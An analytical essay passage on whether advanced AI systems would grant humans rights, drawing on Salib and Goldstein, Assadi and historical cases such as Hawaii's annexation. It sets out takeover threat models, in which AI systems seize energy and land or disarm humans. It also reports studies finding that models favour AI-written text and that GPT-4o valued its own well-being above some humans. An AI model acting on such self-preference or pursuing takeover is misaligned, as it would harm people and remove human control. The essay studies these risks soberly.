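Salib and Goldstein write about rights that humans would give to AI systems. If AI systems were granting rights to humans, the same reasoning would count against natural standing. Humans would have reason to doubt a promise to spare them from needless harm, because AI systems would have to give up land and energy to keep it and would get nothing in return. Partial standing would look safer, because AI systems would gain from each bargain they made with humans.

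This agrees with the Victorian record, in which states with partial recognition survived more often than peoples with only natural recognition. But those states were also harder to conquer, and the model has a similar limitation, because its table assumes that each side can badly hurt the other. Salib and Goldstein apply it to AI systems of moderate power, which means roughly human-level ability with a wide margin either way. They accept that a much stronger system might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. Humans would most need the model to hold for AI systems that could decide what rights humans have, but those systems would probably be closer to this stronger kind, for which the model is least reliable.

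Humans might still be able to do some damage. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system, which, if AI systems took over, would automatically destroy resources they wanted. Assadi notes that a much stronger enemy must often take heavy losses to defeat insurgents. Ethiopia's victory at Adwa did more for its standing than any treaty had. But a threat to wreck the world's data centres would also give AI systems a strong reason to disarm humans first.

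The model also assumes that a neutral court enforces bargains. A British consul at Foochow was not neutral, but he had some reason to make British merchants pay for their tea, because Chinese dealers would otherwise have stopped selling it to them. AI judges would have the same reason to treat humans fairly as long as AI systems wanted what humans were selling.

Salib and Goldstein think AI systems could benefit from trading with humans for a long time, even if they become better than humans at every task. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI system whose only goal was to discover prime numbers might hire humans to maintain its servers so that it could use all its computing power to find primes.

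Whether AI systems would grant humans a middle standing and keep to it depends on which resources the systems are short of. If they are short of chips, they can gain by hiring humans, who don't need chips to live. If they are short of energy, every human uses some of the energy they want, and Salib and Goldstein say the AI systems' incentive would then be to take the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". Humans could also sell land and raw materials, but only once.

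Even if AI systems wanted human labour, they might not pay for it. Cotton planters in the American South used enslaved workers, and King Leopold's agents in the Congo forced people to collect rubber. The theory of comparative advantage explains why a stronger party would want a weaker one to keep working. Whether the stronger party pays wages depends on whether the weaker one is free to refuse, and on who would enforce that freedom.

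### Owning everything first

In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib suggests that how AI systems treat humans will depend significantly on how humans treat them. Unlike Siam and China, humans would at least be able to act first. They would initially own nearly everything, and AI systems would enter a legal order that humans had already built. Assadi relies on this when he argues that humans would not share the fate of the Tasmanians.

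The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares human ownership to that of mice in a city whose laws give them most of the property and all the big decisions. The mice make their choices by running across a board, and the human residents are supposed to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would soon be in charge, although nobody could say exactly when or how. They are surely right about the mice. Some humans, such as small children, keep large fortunes that they could not defend on their own, but only because capable adults enforce the law for them.

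Hawaii is a more realistic test, because Hawaiians and American settlers shared a legal system for decades. The kingdom introduced private ownership of land in 1848 and began letting foreigners buy it in 1850. Foreign planters grew rich under these laws. In 1887 an armed group forced the king to accept a constitution that took away most of his power and set a property qualification that kept most native Hawaiians from voting for the upper house. The monarchy was overthrown in 1893.

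Private land titles mostly survived the overthrow and the American annexation, as Assadi would predict. But the newcomers already owned much of the private land. The United States also took over about 1.8 million acres of crown and government land, and in 1910 an American court rejected the former queen's claim to compensation for the crown lands. Sharing a legal system protected individual owners fairly well, but Hawaiians still lost control of that system.

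Humans might therefore go from full control to partial standing without AI systems having to decide how much standing to grant them. Humans could sell assets, hand over administration because AI systems did it better, and eventually find that they could no longer change the rules. The Ottoman Empire went through something similar when privileges that a strong sultan had granted to foreigners became limits on his weaker successors.

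Regaining full standing could be harder for humans than it was for Japan. Japan knew roughly what the powers wanted, and European courts did not change radically while it trained its judges. AI systems could keep improving, and might raise their standards faster than humans could meet them.

Assadi suggests that humans could keep up by upgrading themselves or running as digital copies of human brains. Filan expects this to be harder than upgrading AI systems, because engineers can design an AI system to be easy to improve, while the brain did not evolve to be. Assadi replies that humans would not have to be as easy to upgrade as AI systems, only good enough to take part. Nobody has yet done anything like this. Humans might have more luck hiring AI systems to represent them, as Siam hired a Belgian lawyer to explain its rights to Europe.

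Humans' biggest advantage is that they design the AI systems, whereas China had no influence over how the British brought up their children. Assadi thinks companies can already train a model to care about people, and gives Anthropic's Claude as an example. Filan answers that this is weak evidence about other companies' models, or about much more capable ones. If such training works and lasts, humans may not have to rely on the fear of being next for protection. But Assadi expects values to drift as AI systems build on each other, and wants property rights as a second safeguard.

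### How current models weigh humans against AI systems

Walter Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, borrowed a method from studies of job discrimination to test whether language models favour text written by language models. They asked models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between two consumer products, academic papers or films, one described by a human and the other by a language model. The models consistently leaned towards the items that a model had described. With products, GPT-4 chose descriptions written by GPT-4 about nine times in ten, while a small group of human judges preferred them about a third of the time.

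The human judges matter because the AI descriptions might have been better. The judges' choices suggest that this was not so for products. For papers and films, the judges also leaned towards the AI versions, so the evidence of bias is weaker there. The models were choosing between pieces of writing, and nobody told them that a human would lose by their choice. An AI tribunal's preference for a certain style could still hurt the townspeople if they wrote their own pleadings, though they could avoid this by having a model write them.

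To study models' values more directly, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made each model choose between many pairs of possible outcomes and worked out how strongly it seemed to value each one. Larger models gave more consistent answers. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of some other AI systems above that of certain people.

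These results are unsettling but hard to interpret. A model that must choose will answer even if it has no settled view, and its hypothetical answers may not predict what it would do with real money or land. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and newer models may answer differently.

No model in either experiment owned property or saw another model lose any, so neither experiment tests Assadi's theory. A better test would give models of different abilities their own accounts, let the strongest vote to confiscate a human player's savings, and record whether the weaker ones objected. The experimenters could then tell the weaker models that upgraded versions would replace them in the next round, and check whether that changed their votes.
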